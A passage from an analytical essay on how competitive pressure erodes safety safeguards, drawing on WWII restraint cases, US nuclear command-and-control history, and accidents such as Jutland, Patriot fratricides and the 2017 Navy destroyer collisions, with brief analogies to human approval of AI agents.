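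### Which explanation does best

A simpler tally than Legro's covers six cases, each with the outcome one would expect from the strength of the law and the military service's culture.

| Case | What happened | Legal norm predicts | Culture predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| German submarines | Limits gone within months | Restraint | Attack |
| British submarines | Limits held about seven months, then gave way in some waters | Restraint | Restraint |
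| US submarines | Limits gone on the first day | Restraint | Restraint |
| British bombers | Limits began to go in May 1940 | Attack | Attack |
| German bombers against Britain | Limits mostly held until September 1940 | Attack | Restraint |
| Gas between Britain and Germany | Ban held | Unclear | Restraint |

The explanation based on military culture is right about three cases (German submarines, British bombers and gas), half right about two in which restraint lasted for a time, and wrong about American submarines. The explanation based on the strength of legal rules is clearly right only about British bombers and clearly wrong about German and American submarines. Legro also concludes that military culture explains the pattern better.

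Military advantage is harder to assess as an explanation. It fits the American order very well and the non-use of gas fairly well. It fits the cases of German submarines and British bombers only if "advantage" means what officers believed they would gain, and those beliefs came largely from their service's culture.

Six cases from one war can't prove much, and they aren't independent, because each side was watching the other. The argument also risks being circular, because a historian who knows that the German navy attacked merchant ships will find it easy to describe its culture as aggressive. Legro's use of prewar documents reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

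### Retaliation, taboo and opponents who could not reply

Fear of retaliation is an alternative explanation for why neither side used gas, but it is not enough on its own. Each side could have gassed the other's cities. Germany could not be sure that it alone had nerve agents. A chemist advising Hitler said, wrongly, that the Allies probably had them too, so at least some of Germany's restraint may have rested on this mistake. But Britain and Germany could also bomb each other's cities, and the limits on bombing still broke down. The practical drawbacks of gas may also have discouraged its use. It depends on the wind, troops with masks can survive it, and it slows the side that uses it.

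The record outside Europe makes retaliation look more important. Italy had accepted the Geneva Protocol but still sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and civilians in 1935 and 1936. Japan used gas repeatedly in China from the late 1930s but largely refrained from using it against American and British forces. Ethiopia and China had little protection against gas and almost no way to retaliate.

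Japan's conduct is hard to explain by culture alone, because one army behaved differently towards different enemies at the same time. It also counts against the practical objections, since Japanese commanders evidently found gas useful against troops without masks.

The political scientist Richard Price gives a different account in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo*. He argues that gas became a mark of uncivilised conduct through a long and partly accidental history, and that the stigma then shaped what governments would consider. Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that deterrence alone cannot explain the non-use of chemical or nuclear weapons. In an interview for BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, Price said that states that used gas but refused to admit it strengthened the belief that its use was aberrant. He also thinks the stigma hardened over time because people never got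 used to pictures of gassed civilians as they did to pictures of bombed ones.

Price (2013) applied the argument to the August 2013 gas attack in Syria. Both sides in the civil war denied responsibility, and Price read the public reaction as reinforcing the taboo. This was optimistic as a forecast, since international investigators held the Syrian government responsible for another sarin attack in April 2017. The argument is also hard to disprove, because both non-use and use followed by denial count as evidence that the taboo is strong. Denial may only show that a government fears punishment.

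Price's account and Legro's can be combined, because the taboo could be one of the causes of the culture. An army that expects public disgust at gas has a reason not to build its plans around it, and after twenty years without such plans, few of its officers would argue for using gas. The submarine rule had no comparable effect in Germany, where the navy had a tradition of attacking trade before governments agreed to the protocol.

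### When a restraint survives

In these cases, a restraint lasted when a military service could do its main job without the forbidden method and when the enemy could retaliate in kind. Both factors mattered more than the wording of the rule. A restraint failed when observing it meant giving up most of a weapon's value.

For most of the war, both armies gave up little by observing the gas ban, so its survival is only modest evidence against the claim that a close race makes the erosion of safeguards almost inevitable. The submarine protocol hampered its signatories from the first day, and three of the main ones had abandoned it in practice by the end of 1941.

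On this evidence, a rule requiring a person to approve every step a network-defence agent takes is vulnerable in the way the submarine protocol was. Requiring approval before a rare, very large strike is less of a handicap and should last longer. Governments now negotiating over autonomous weapons will be able to tell little from signatures about whether a rule will survive a war. Training and war plans should be a better guide, although almost nothing in the US Navy's own training pointed to the order that Stark sent on 7 December.

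## What the archives show about control of nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapon should always work when a president orders its use and never go off otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the "always/never" problem, because measures that help with one goal usually hurt the other. Crews can use a bomb quickly if it is already on an aircraft, but the aircraft can crash with the bomb on board. In a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Scott Sagan writes that politicians who demanded both from American commanders were asking them "to do the impossible". Rivalry pushes governments towards "always", because an enemy who strikes first may destroy weapons that are slow to fire.

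American officials argued about this trade-off mostly in secret, and the US government has since declassified many of their papers. These papers are better evidence of motive than speeches, but an agency's papers tend to favour that agency, censors still withhold parts of the record, and much less Soviet material is available.

### Custody and advance permission

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, held American nuclear weapons unless the president ordered their transfer to the military. Within 15 years, presidents had transferred nearly all of them. Belk passed the commission's account of the transfers to President Kennedy's national security adviser in *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*.

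Transfers from the Atomic Energy Commission to the military began in August 1950, two months into the Korean War, when non-nuclear parts went to bases in Britain. In 1953 Eisenhower released nuclear components to match the parts the military already held. From June 1956 military officers could act as the commission's custodians, so the commission could keep formal custody of a weapon that a military officer guarded. By the 1961 budget year the commission held less than 10 per cent of the stockpile.

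The commission also lost a dispute over whether crews should train with real nuclear weapons. It feared an accidental explosion and wanted them to use dummies. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, replied that real weapons were essential to readiness, and Eisenhower sided with the military in November 1960.

The timing is consistent with rivalry as a cause, though technology also mattered. Early bombs had a removable nuclear core, which civilians could store separately. Later bombs had the core sealed inside, so custody could no longer be divided this way. The military wanted sealed bombs largely because they were quicker to use, so rivalry affected custody partly through the bombs' design. The 1946 law gave little protection because it let the president make exceptions.

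Eisenhower also gave some commanders permission to use nuclear weapons without asking him first. Burr (2001) published the orders, with some passages still blacked out, in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*. Commanders could respond with nuclear weapons to a nuclear attack on the United States or a major assault on large American forces abroad, but only until they could reach the president or a stand-in. For forces abroad, the orders mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks. If Soviet-led armies had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany with tanks, the US commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first.

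Eisenhower worked to keep this authority narrow. He objected that giving it to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", tightened the wording several times and wanted only six or seven commanders to read it. Commanders still had such authority during the crises of the early 1960s, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). (The archive is a research institute in Washington that obtains and publishes declassified documents.)

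Eisenhower's orders were delegation in the sense used earlier, and they are strong evidence that rivalry can loosen a safeguard. The reason given for them in the private papers was that a Soviet attack might leave no time to consult. He hid the orders from the public and from allies, so he can't have been using the Soviet threat as a public excuse for them.

### Armed bombers in the air

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American planners feared that missiles would destroy their bombers on the ground. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, began keeping some B-52s in the air with live hydrogen bombs. In the early 1960s about a dozen were usually flying.

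In January 1961 a B-52 carrying two nuclear bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had kept one of the bombs from exploding. In January 1966 another B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain, and the conventional explosives in two of its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium over farmland. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, wanted to end the flights of nuclear-armed bombers, but the Joint Chiefs resisted and the two sides compromised on four a day. The flights stopped after January 1968, when a B-52 carrying four bombs caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule in Greenland.

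American officials knew by 1961 that the Soviet lead in missiles did not exist, yet the bomber flights continued for seven more years. By 1968 the United States had hundreds of missiles in silos and submarines that could survive a first strike, so airborne bombers added much less. The accidents ended a practice that had already lost most of its military value, and this case does not show whether they would have ended a more useful one.

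The accidents also gave engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American bombs, a stronger case for safer designs. Some improvements came earlier. According to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), a refit of the stockpile in 1959–61 added sensors that kept a warhead from arming until they detected the forces of a real flight. Two months after Thule, a Pentagon official set numerical limits that required the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to be below one in a million per accident.

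Stevens helped lead Sandia's work on a solution, which combined two devices. A "strong link" blocks power to the detonators unless it receives a signal that stray electricity is very unlikely to produce. A "weak link" fails early in a fire, disabling the bomb before the strong link can melt. The first bomb with this design entered service in 1977, but many older weapons still lacked it in 1990. The physics was much less of an obstacle than the cost of replacing weapons that the services believed already worked.

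### Coded locks

A permissive action link is a lock inside a weapon that breaks an electrical connection needed for arming until someone enters the right code. A higher headquarters keeps the code and sends it with the order to fire, so a soldier or thief who has only the weapon can't use it. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong guesses.

The demand for locks came from Congress. Members of its atomic energy committee toured NATO bases in late 1960 and found American bombs on allied aircraft, guarded by as little as one American sentry. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy halted further deliveries to allies until plans for locks were under way. Officials feared "an ally seizing a weapon" or a "psychotic attempt to fire one". In June 1962, four months before the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including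 those of American units, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962).

The Joint Chiefs saw no need for permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons. Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control* quotes their argument that no single device could "increase both safety and readiness". According to a National Security Archive text that OpEdNews reposted, they also distrusted anything that might let someone bypass the chain of command. Engineers first called the locks "prescribed action links", and "permissive" was meant to sound less restrictive. The navy kept the locks off its missile submarines throughout the Cold War, arguing that a submerged crew might never receive the code.

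Kennedy's order concerned allies and rogue soldiers more than the Soviet Union. Locks also allowed the United States to keep thousands of weapons close to the front, so this safeguard made it easier to compete. Resistance to locks was strongest for the missiles and submarines meant to retaliate after a Soviet first strike. In August 1963 officials put off a decision on locks for Minuteman, the main land-based missile, until they had a feasibility report, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

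### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed that the eight-digit code needed to unlock the missiles was 00000000 until 1977 and that every crew knew it. The Air Force told Congress that no such code had ever enabled a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) replied by citing documents, including a 1973 manual that lists zeros as the normal setting for the panel's eight code switches. The launch checklist has no step for changing them. Instead, a crew member turned another switch. The Strategic Air Command's own history for 1977 describes a project to remove "the launch enable code" from the control centres and install panels that needed a code from outside.

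The two sides may be arguing about different things. The manual also mentions a "secure code" that the panel released when someone turned the switch, so the zeros may have been a switch setting and not the code itself. The Air Force's denial would then be literally true, but Blair is right about what matters for safety. Before 1977, the crews already had everything they needed to unlock their missiles, so the lock did nothing to stop them. McNamara, who thought real locks had been in place since the 1960s, was shocked when Blair told him otherwise decades later.

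Crews still had to follow the two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls and both officers must act to launch. Blair writes that crews routinely broke the rule by sleeping on duty, and that the Air Force ignored the violations. The 1977 change came from a plan to save money. Fewer crews would each work more shifts, so the command decided to let one officer nap. That weakened the two-person rule, and the command added a real lock to compensate.

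### Minutes to decide

On 3 October 1979 an Air Force radar picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit and reported it as a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. William Odom, the military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, wrote afterwards that the phone call about the report made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes" (quoted in National Security Archive, *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, 2022).

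Five weeks later, on 9 November, screens at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command, showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not on board. Software that simulated an attack for testing had got into the live display. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that earlier false warnings had been much less convincing.

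The records conflict on what happened next. In *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), defence secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that officers at other command posts noticed inconsistencies within 60 seconds. The screens showed more than 200 missiles from submarines, while working radars detected none. Brown wrote that officials judged the alarm false in under six minutes. But according to a later summary by the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. The command posts may have disagreed with one another, and Brown had a reason to reassure the president.

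In the best-known account of these alarms, Robert Gates, later defence secretary, recalled that Brzezinski was a minute away from waking Carter when he learned in a third call that other sensors had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) places this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) places it in June 1980.

The June alarms are better documented because the Senate investigated them. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reconstructs the first one. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a display at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The duty officer sent bomber crews to start their engines and telephoned NORAD, which had detected nothing. The display cleared and then showed land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's screens showed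 a different attack.

A faulty chip caused the false alarm. NORAD tested its lines by continually sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip turned some of the zeros into twos, and NORAD had no display showing what it was sending. The alarm recurred three days later while engineers were looking for the fault.

Within minutes, officers at all the command posts had decided that the data were wrong because the sensors showed no launches, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and the data showed different attacks at different posts. The officers also had plenty of practice evaluating warnings, since between January 1979 and June 1980 the command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about odd readings and another 147 about possible threats. Only four led to a higher-level conference, and none led to the final level, which would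 have included the president.

The reviewers could catch the error because some sensor data reached them without going through the faulty equipment. An officer who approves an AI agent's proposal after reading only the agent's own summary has no independent information to check it against.

NORAD then changed the test message and added a display of its outgoing warnings. The Strategic Air Command had told its duty officer to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, but now the officer usually had to compare the two sources first. This added a step to one of the force's most urgent decisions while relations with Moscow were getting worse. Hart and Goldwater also wanted to exempt warning computers from normal purchasing rules. An upgrade typically took five to seven years under those rules, so in this case removing a procedure might have made the system safer.

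### The Soviet alarm and Perimeter

On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge at the warning centre south of Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that the satellite system was new and unreliable, and that ground radars had detected nothing. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as rocket flames. Petrov's job was to report an attack, not to order a response. This account relies heavily on later interviews.

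NATO's Able Archer exercise in November 1983 ended in simulated nuclear strikes, according to the scenario published by the National Security Archive (2016). Some Soviet air units went on higher alert, but historians disagree about how much Soviet leaders feared a real attack.

Soviet leaders worried that an American strike would kill them before they could respond. Eisenhower had dealt with the same worry by giving authority to generals in advance. The Soviet answer was Perimeter, a partly automatic command system that began service in the mid-1980s. Its main steps were:

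1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on.
2. Sensors checked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the system checked whether it could still reach the leadership.
3. If there had been explosions and the leaders did not respond, authority passed to a few officers in a deep bunker.
4. Those officers could launch special rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles.

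David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* relies on Soviet insiders, including Valery Yarynich, a retired officer who worked on the Perimeter system. They told Hoffman that designers had considered a fully automatic version but the leadership rejected it. Several insiders described the bunker crew, which is reasonable evidence that people stayed in the launch chain, but Russia has not declassified records that could confirm it. Yarynich also thought that Perimeter made the Soviet Union safer, because a leader who knew that retaliation was certain could wait to find out whether a warning was real.

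But the bunker crew was a weaker safeguard than Petrov. Petrov could check the satellite warning against radar and call his superiors. The crew would have lost contact with everyone who could tell them more, and the system would already have indicated that the conditions for launch had been met. Blair was uneasy that the system left launch orders to so few people "with so much automation".

### Can a careful organisation avoid accidents?

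Sagan used American nuclear records in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) to test two theories. High-reliability theorists believe that an organisation can run dangerous technology almost without accidents if its leaders put safety first, provide backups, train constantly and learn from mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow's normal-accident theory predicts that some systems will eventually fail however well people run them, because they are so complex that their parts interact in unexpected ways and so tightly linked that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it.

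The US nuclear force should have been an easy case for the optimists, because it had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. Sagan looked for near misses and for signs that the organisations had learned from them.

On 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey mistakenly reported a missile launched from Cuba towards Florida. They were running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite appeared over the horizon. Test data also caused a false alarm at NORAD in 1979.

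Backup systems could also create danger. The B-52 that crashed near Thule had been monitoring the base's warning radar so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack from a broken communication link. If its bombs had exploded near the base, they could have destroyed both the radar and the bomber monitoring it. Commanders in the United States would have seen what looked like the start of a war.

Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured normal-accident theory. Critics, among them the reliability theorist Todd La Porte, objected that the two theories are harder to separate than he suggested. A near miss that someone catches can count as a success for reliability theory, and a theory that predicts rare accidents at no particular time is almost impossible to disprove. Sagan's evidence better supports the claim that organisations learn poorly from near misses than the claim that accidents are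 inevitable. Officials tended to blame a chip or a tape, and Sagan argued that this kept them from examining the design of the warning system as a whole.

### Sharing safety with a rival

Governments sometimes want their enemies to have better safeguards. In the early 1960s, American officials described the idea of coded locks in public and to Soviet contacts, hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt it. But in the 1990s the United States declined to help China with locks, and after 2001 it gave Pakistan only limited assistance.

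The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares cases like these in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) and argues that whether rivals can help each other secure their weapons depends largely on the technology. Officials can explain the principle of a simple lock in a speech without revealing how a bomb works. More advanced systems require engineers from both sides to work together for a long time, which could expose weapon secrets or lead one side to suspect the other of planting a fault. American and Russian laboratories managed this in the 1990s only after their scientists had built trust.

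With so few cases, politics could explain much of the pattern. For example, relations with China worsened after 1989, and international law limits help to Pakistan. The sharing in the 1960s still counts against the view that rivals will always treat safety as a sacrifice, because the Americans lost almost nothing by giving the idea away.

### Who imposed the safeguards that lasted

Coded locks, two-person crews and safer warheads all remained in use after the Cold War. According to the Department of War, Minuteman crews need codes from outside to enable a missile, and both crew members must then act to launch it.

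Outsiders forced most of these changes on the services. Congress and Kennedy imposed the locks, and laboratory engineers pressed for safer bombs for two decades. But the Atomic Energy Commission, also an outsider, lost custody of the weapons. Under its custody, crews had to wait for a civilian to hand over a weapon, whereas a lock opens quickly once the code arrives. A lock is also part of the weapon, so a commander can't waive it with a memo, though a service can leave it useless without telling the people who ordered it, as happened with the Minuteman panels.

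Kennedy's 1962 order came in one of the most dangerous years of the Cold War, so it is good evidence against the claim that a close race makes the erosion of safeguards almost inevitable. But the forces that most needed to fire before a Soviet strike destroyed them were the last to get real locks. This fits the idea that rivalry erodes safeguards that delay each action, and leaves more room for those that engineers can build in beforehand.

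The end of the Cold War reversed only some of the erosion of safeguards. American bombers came off constant ground alert in 1991, but the Minuteman force stayed ready to launch within minutes (National Security Archive, 2019). *Guarding the unthinkable* (European Leadership Network, 2025) still urged nuclear-armed states to review their safeguards regularly.

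## Accident investigations where speed displaced procedure

After a fatal accident, investigators can demand the training records, software settings and testimony that reveal how safeguards were weakened. But their reports can't be used to estimate how often skipping a step ends in disaster, because nobody investigates the crews that skipped it and came home safely. Investigators also know how events turned out, which makes an ambiguous warning look obvious.

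In each of the three disasters below, people put speed ahead of a safety procedure. The pressure to move quickly came partly from an enemy and partly from schedules, budgets and habit.

### Open magazines at Jutland

On 31 May 1916 six British battlecruisers under Vice Admiral David Beatty met five German ones in the North Sea. A battlecruiser carried a battleship's guns but had thinner armour, which made it faster. Two of Beatty's ships, *Indefatigable* and *Queen Mary*, blew up, and a third British battlecruiser, *Invincible*, blew up later that day. Lambert (1998), in *"Our Bloody Ships" or "Our Bloody System"?*, points out that none had taken many hits. About 3,300 men died on the three ships, nearly half of the 6,768 British killed and wounded in the whole battle (Brooks, 2016, *The Battle of Jutland*).

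The guns used cordite, a propellant that came in silk bags. Crews stored the bags in a magazine deep inside the ship and sent them up to the turret in stages. Closed doors and a limit on bags outside the magazine were meant to stop a turret fire from reaching it. Both precautions slowed loading. To shoot faster, crews left doors open, took bags out of their protective cases early and piled them near the guns. A fire could then spread from bag to bag until it reached the magazine.

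Lambert blames these practices for the explosions. The navy's own investigation reached no agreement on the cause, according to Rasor, in *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography*.

The Royal Navy had valued fast shooting since before the war, when ships competed for gunnery prizes. At the Battle of Dogger Bank in January 1915, Beatty's force sank one large German ship but let three escape. Many of its officers concluded that they should fire faster and overwhelm the enemy early. Their base at Rosyth had no good firing range nearby, so they had few chances to practise accuracy, but crews could practise loading in harbour.

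The officers wanted speed in order to beat a particular enemy, which looks like competitive pressure. The German navy was under the same pressure but learned something different from the same battle. At Dogger Bank, a British shell started a fire that burned out two turrets of the battlecruiser *Seydlitz* and killed about 160 men. The ship survived because its crew flooded the magazines, and German crews afterwards kept fewer charges outside them. The British had no comparable fire to learn from.

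There are two main rival explanations for the British losses:

- Thin armour. Lambert acknowledges that nearly all authorities consider the battlecruisers' armour inadequate, and the standard account blames a single German shell for each loss.
- Unstable propellant. British cordite burned violently and deteriorated in storage. The battleship *Vanguard* blew up at anchor in July 1917 with no enemy nearby, killing more than 800 men, and bad cordite is a likely cause. German ships kept most of their propellant in brass cases, and several of their turrets burned at Jutland without the ship exploding.

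All three explanations could be true at once. A shell had to get through the armour, and bags of cordite had to be lying in the fire's path and burn fast enough to burst the ship. Beatty's flagship *Lion* is the closest test of Lambert's explanation, because it had similar armour and the same kind of propellant. Its chief gunner, Alexander Grant, had restored strict limits on loose charges in 1915. At Jutland a shell broke into one of its turrets, and a fire later spread downwards and killed the men below. But the crew had shut the magazine doors and flooded the magazine, and *Lion* survived. This is only one ship, and the timely order to flood the magazine may have mattered as much as Grant's rules, but it is still decent evidence that how crews handled cordite could determine whether a hit destroyed a turret or the whole ship.

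### How Patriot crews came to approve the machine's choice

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes how the 1991 Gulf War changed the Army's use of the missile defense system. Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to control each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode. The Army considered the results a triumph and began to rely on that mode. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning that this would end badly, but couldn't persuade the officials responsible. Over the next decade, the Army cut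 crews' training and staffed the crews with less experienced people.

Tests had shown that Patriot's software sometimes mistook one kind of aircraft or missile for another. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that this information never reached operators' training, which consisted largely of rote drills. The Army conceded in a briefing that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had let operators' other skills atrophy (*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, Government Executive, 2003).

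In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait as it returned from Iraq, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) makes it possible to reconstruct the sequence:

1. Programmers had given Patriot very broad criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The criteria covered models from all over the world, not just the threat from Iraq.
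2. The Tornado began its descent towards its base, and its flight path happened to match those criteria.
3. Patriot sent an electronic query asking the aircraft to identify itself as friendly. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about, so there was no reply. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second, simpler form of identification.
4. The operators saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had little other information about the aircraft around them.
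5. They fired. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the aircraft's changing path would probably have made Patriot reclassify it.

The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley gives less than 10 seconds. The two may be measuring different parts of the engagement. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found that the operators had followed existing procedures and the rules of engagement. But they had very little to check the classification against, so the human decision those rules required added almost no protection.

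Commanders then tried to add a second check. They left Patriot in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until a person brought a launcher to "ready". On 2 April radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The officer had either forgotten or never known that the batteries below were in automatic mode, which meant the order allowed the first available launcher to fire. The interceptor flew towards the false track, hit a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot.

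(In a third incident, on 25 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery. Nobody was hurt.)

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reported that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the war's 30 days. American Patriot crews fired in only 11 engagements, and two of these, or 18 per cent, were mistaken shootdowns. That was about one shootdown per 20,000 sorties, so operators would have been right to believe that the software almost never confused an aircraft with a missile, but they would still have had good reason to doubt an alert. Later experiments have measured this kind of automation bias directly.

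The threat from Iraq partly explains why human checks on Patriot weakened. Missiles arrive too fast for slow approval, and automation had benefits. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened areas it was defending, and none caused any damage. But the speed of an enemy's missiles doesn't explain why the Army shortened training during the 1990s, when it had just won the 1991 Gulf War and faced no comparable rival. Hawley blames self-congratulation after that victory, which would mean the checks weakened because the Army felt safe.

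*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) emphasises how the Pentagon buys software. Contractors typically settle the design first and let the soldiers who will use the software try it only near the end, when big changes are expensive. This helps explain why known faults survived. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that the electronic identification system had performed poorly in many exercises but had never been properly fixed. Procurement and training probably made each other worse, because the Army assumed that operators would compensate for the software's errors and never tested whether they could.

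Hindsight affected the inquiries too. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F-18 case because the missile could still have been stopped after launch. Hawley considered this unfair, since the officer had done what the Army taught. Hawley's own warning in the 1992 paper deserves similar caution, because people remember it for coming true and nobody has counted the warnings from that period that didn't. The test results are stronger evidence, since they recorded the misclassifications before the war.

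### Expired certificates in the Pacific

On 17 June 2017 the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. On 21 August another destroyer, the USS *John S. McCain*, collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten died. Both destroyers were based at Yokosuka, Japan.

US warships need certifications, which crews earn by showing that they can do particular jobs, such as seamanship or air defence. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tracked them for the cruisers and destroyers based in Japan. Pendleton (2017), in *Navy Readiness*, told the Senate that 7 per cent were out of date in January 2015 and 37 per cent in June 2017. More than two-thirds of the expired certifications had lapsed at least five months earlier. The *Fitzgerald* lacked all 10 of its warfare certifications and the *McCain* 6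 of 10, according to The Maritime Executive's *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (2017). The Navy objected to the findings.

Planned schedules for cruisers and destroyers explain much of the increase:

| Planned use of time | Based in the United States | Based in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 18% | 33% |
| Training | 26% | 0% |
| Deployment | 19% | 67% |
| Sustainment (between deployments) | 36% | 0% |

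Crews in Japan had to train whenever they could find time, which Navy staff called "train on the margins".

When a ship's certification lapsed, commanders could request a waiver to keep sailing, usually with a written plan for managing the risk, and superiors came to grant these requests routinely. Because each request concerned one ship with a mission to carry out, an officer could approve it for good reasons without having to decide whether more than a third of the certifications in Japan should be out of date. The Navy's summary of its Strategic Readiness Review describes prolonged departures from standards that became normal and then institutionalised.

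Navy crews based in the United States completed their certifications before deploying, with few exceptions, and then sailed to some of the same waters as the ships based in Japan, so facing a rival didn't itself prevent training. The Japan-based crews missed certifications more often. Their ships were the closest to China and North Korea, which fits the prediction that rivalry erodes safeguards first on the ships nearest the rival, but the Navy had also planned their schedules to keep them available as much as possible.

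The Navy's fleet shrank from 333 ships in 1998 to 277 in 2017, while about 100 remained deployed overseas at any time. The Navy had also cut crew sizes in the early 2000s to save on pay, and some sailors were working more than 100 hours a week. It could have kept its training standards by sending fewer ships to sea, but it cut training time instead, probably in part because allies and adversaries would notice a missing ship more readily than an expired training certificate.

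Expired certifications are only modest evidence about what caused the two collisions. Eight of the 11 cruisers and destroyers in Japan had expired certifications in seamanship and two kinds of warfare, according to KJRH's *Concerns raised over safety of US Navy's Pacific fleet*. Two ships picked at random from the 11 would both be among those eight about half the time.

*Machine Failing* gives a more direct cause for the *McCain* collision. The ship had a new touch-screen steering system, and its commander regularly used a backup mode that removed some safeguards, partly because he didn't understand some of the automated functions. In that mode, crew members at different stations could take control of the steering, and they lost track of who controlled which propeller. The Navy hadn't consulted its own specialists in how people use machines. The watch team was also badly short of sleep and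 poorly trained on the system. Improving either the training or the controls might have compensated for the flaws in the other.

Ding also examines a success, which accident boards rarely do. During the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, the US Air Force used planning software from its own programming unit to schedule flights that carried more than 120,000 people. The programmers fixed faults during the operation. A high tempo therefore doesn't always make software fail, though a scheduling tool tolerates errors much better than a missile battery does.

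### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" in a 1996 book about the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing its seven crew members. Hot gas wasn't supposed to damage the rubber seals in shuttle booster rockets at all. Engineers found damage after a flight in 1981, but the flight had ended safely, so they analysed the damage and judged it acceptable. Later flights brought worse damage, and after each safe return, engineers accepted a wider range of damage as normal. When managers debated launching *Challenger* in unusually cold weather, they could point to a long record of damaged seals that hadn't failed.

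Vaughan argues that NASA's engineers and managers mostly followed its procedures but changed what counted as a deviation in small steps, each of which looked reasonable given the last. This differs from the common idea that people got used to breaking rules. A good example therefore needs repeated departures from a standard, no immediate disaster, and people who sincerely come to consider the departures acceptable.

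Jutland fits this pattern fairly well. Piling up cordite let guns fire faster, and ships that did it survived earlier battles, so each battle seemed to confirm that the practice was safe. But crews were breaking an explicit safety rule, and Grant recognised the danger as soon as he looked for it.

The Patriot case partly resembles that of the shuttle's seals. Hawley writes that the Army "edged into" the situation as each upgrade moved operators further from direct control. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991 but no shootdowns, and officials dismissed later test failures as training problems to fix another time. However, the move to automatic mode was a deliberate choice after a war, and the crews who fired in 2003 had no idea that they were departing from anything.

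Routine waivers in the Pacific are the best example of safeguards eroding through small, accepted steps. But the GAO warned the Navy in May 2015 that crews had no dedicated training time. The Pentagon agreed, and the Navy drew up new schedules, but by August 2017 it hadn't put them into use for the cruisers and destroyers based in Japan. Senior officials therefore still saw the problem but gave it a low priority.

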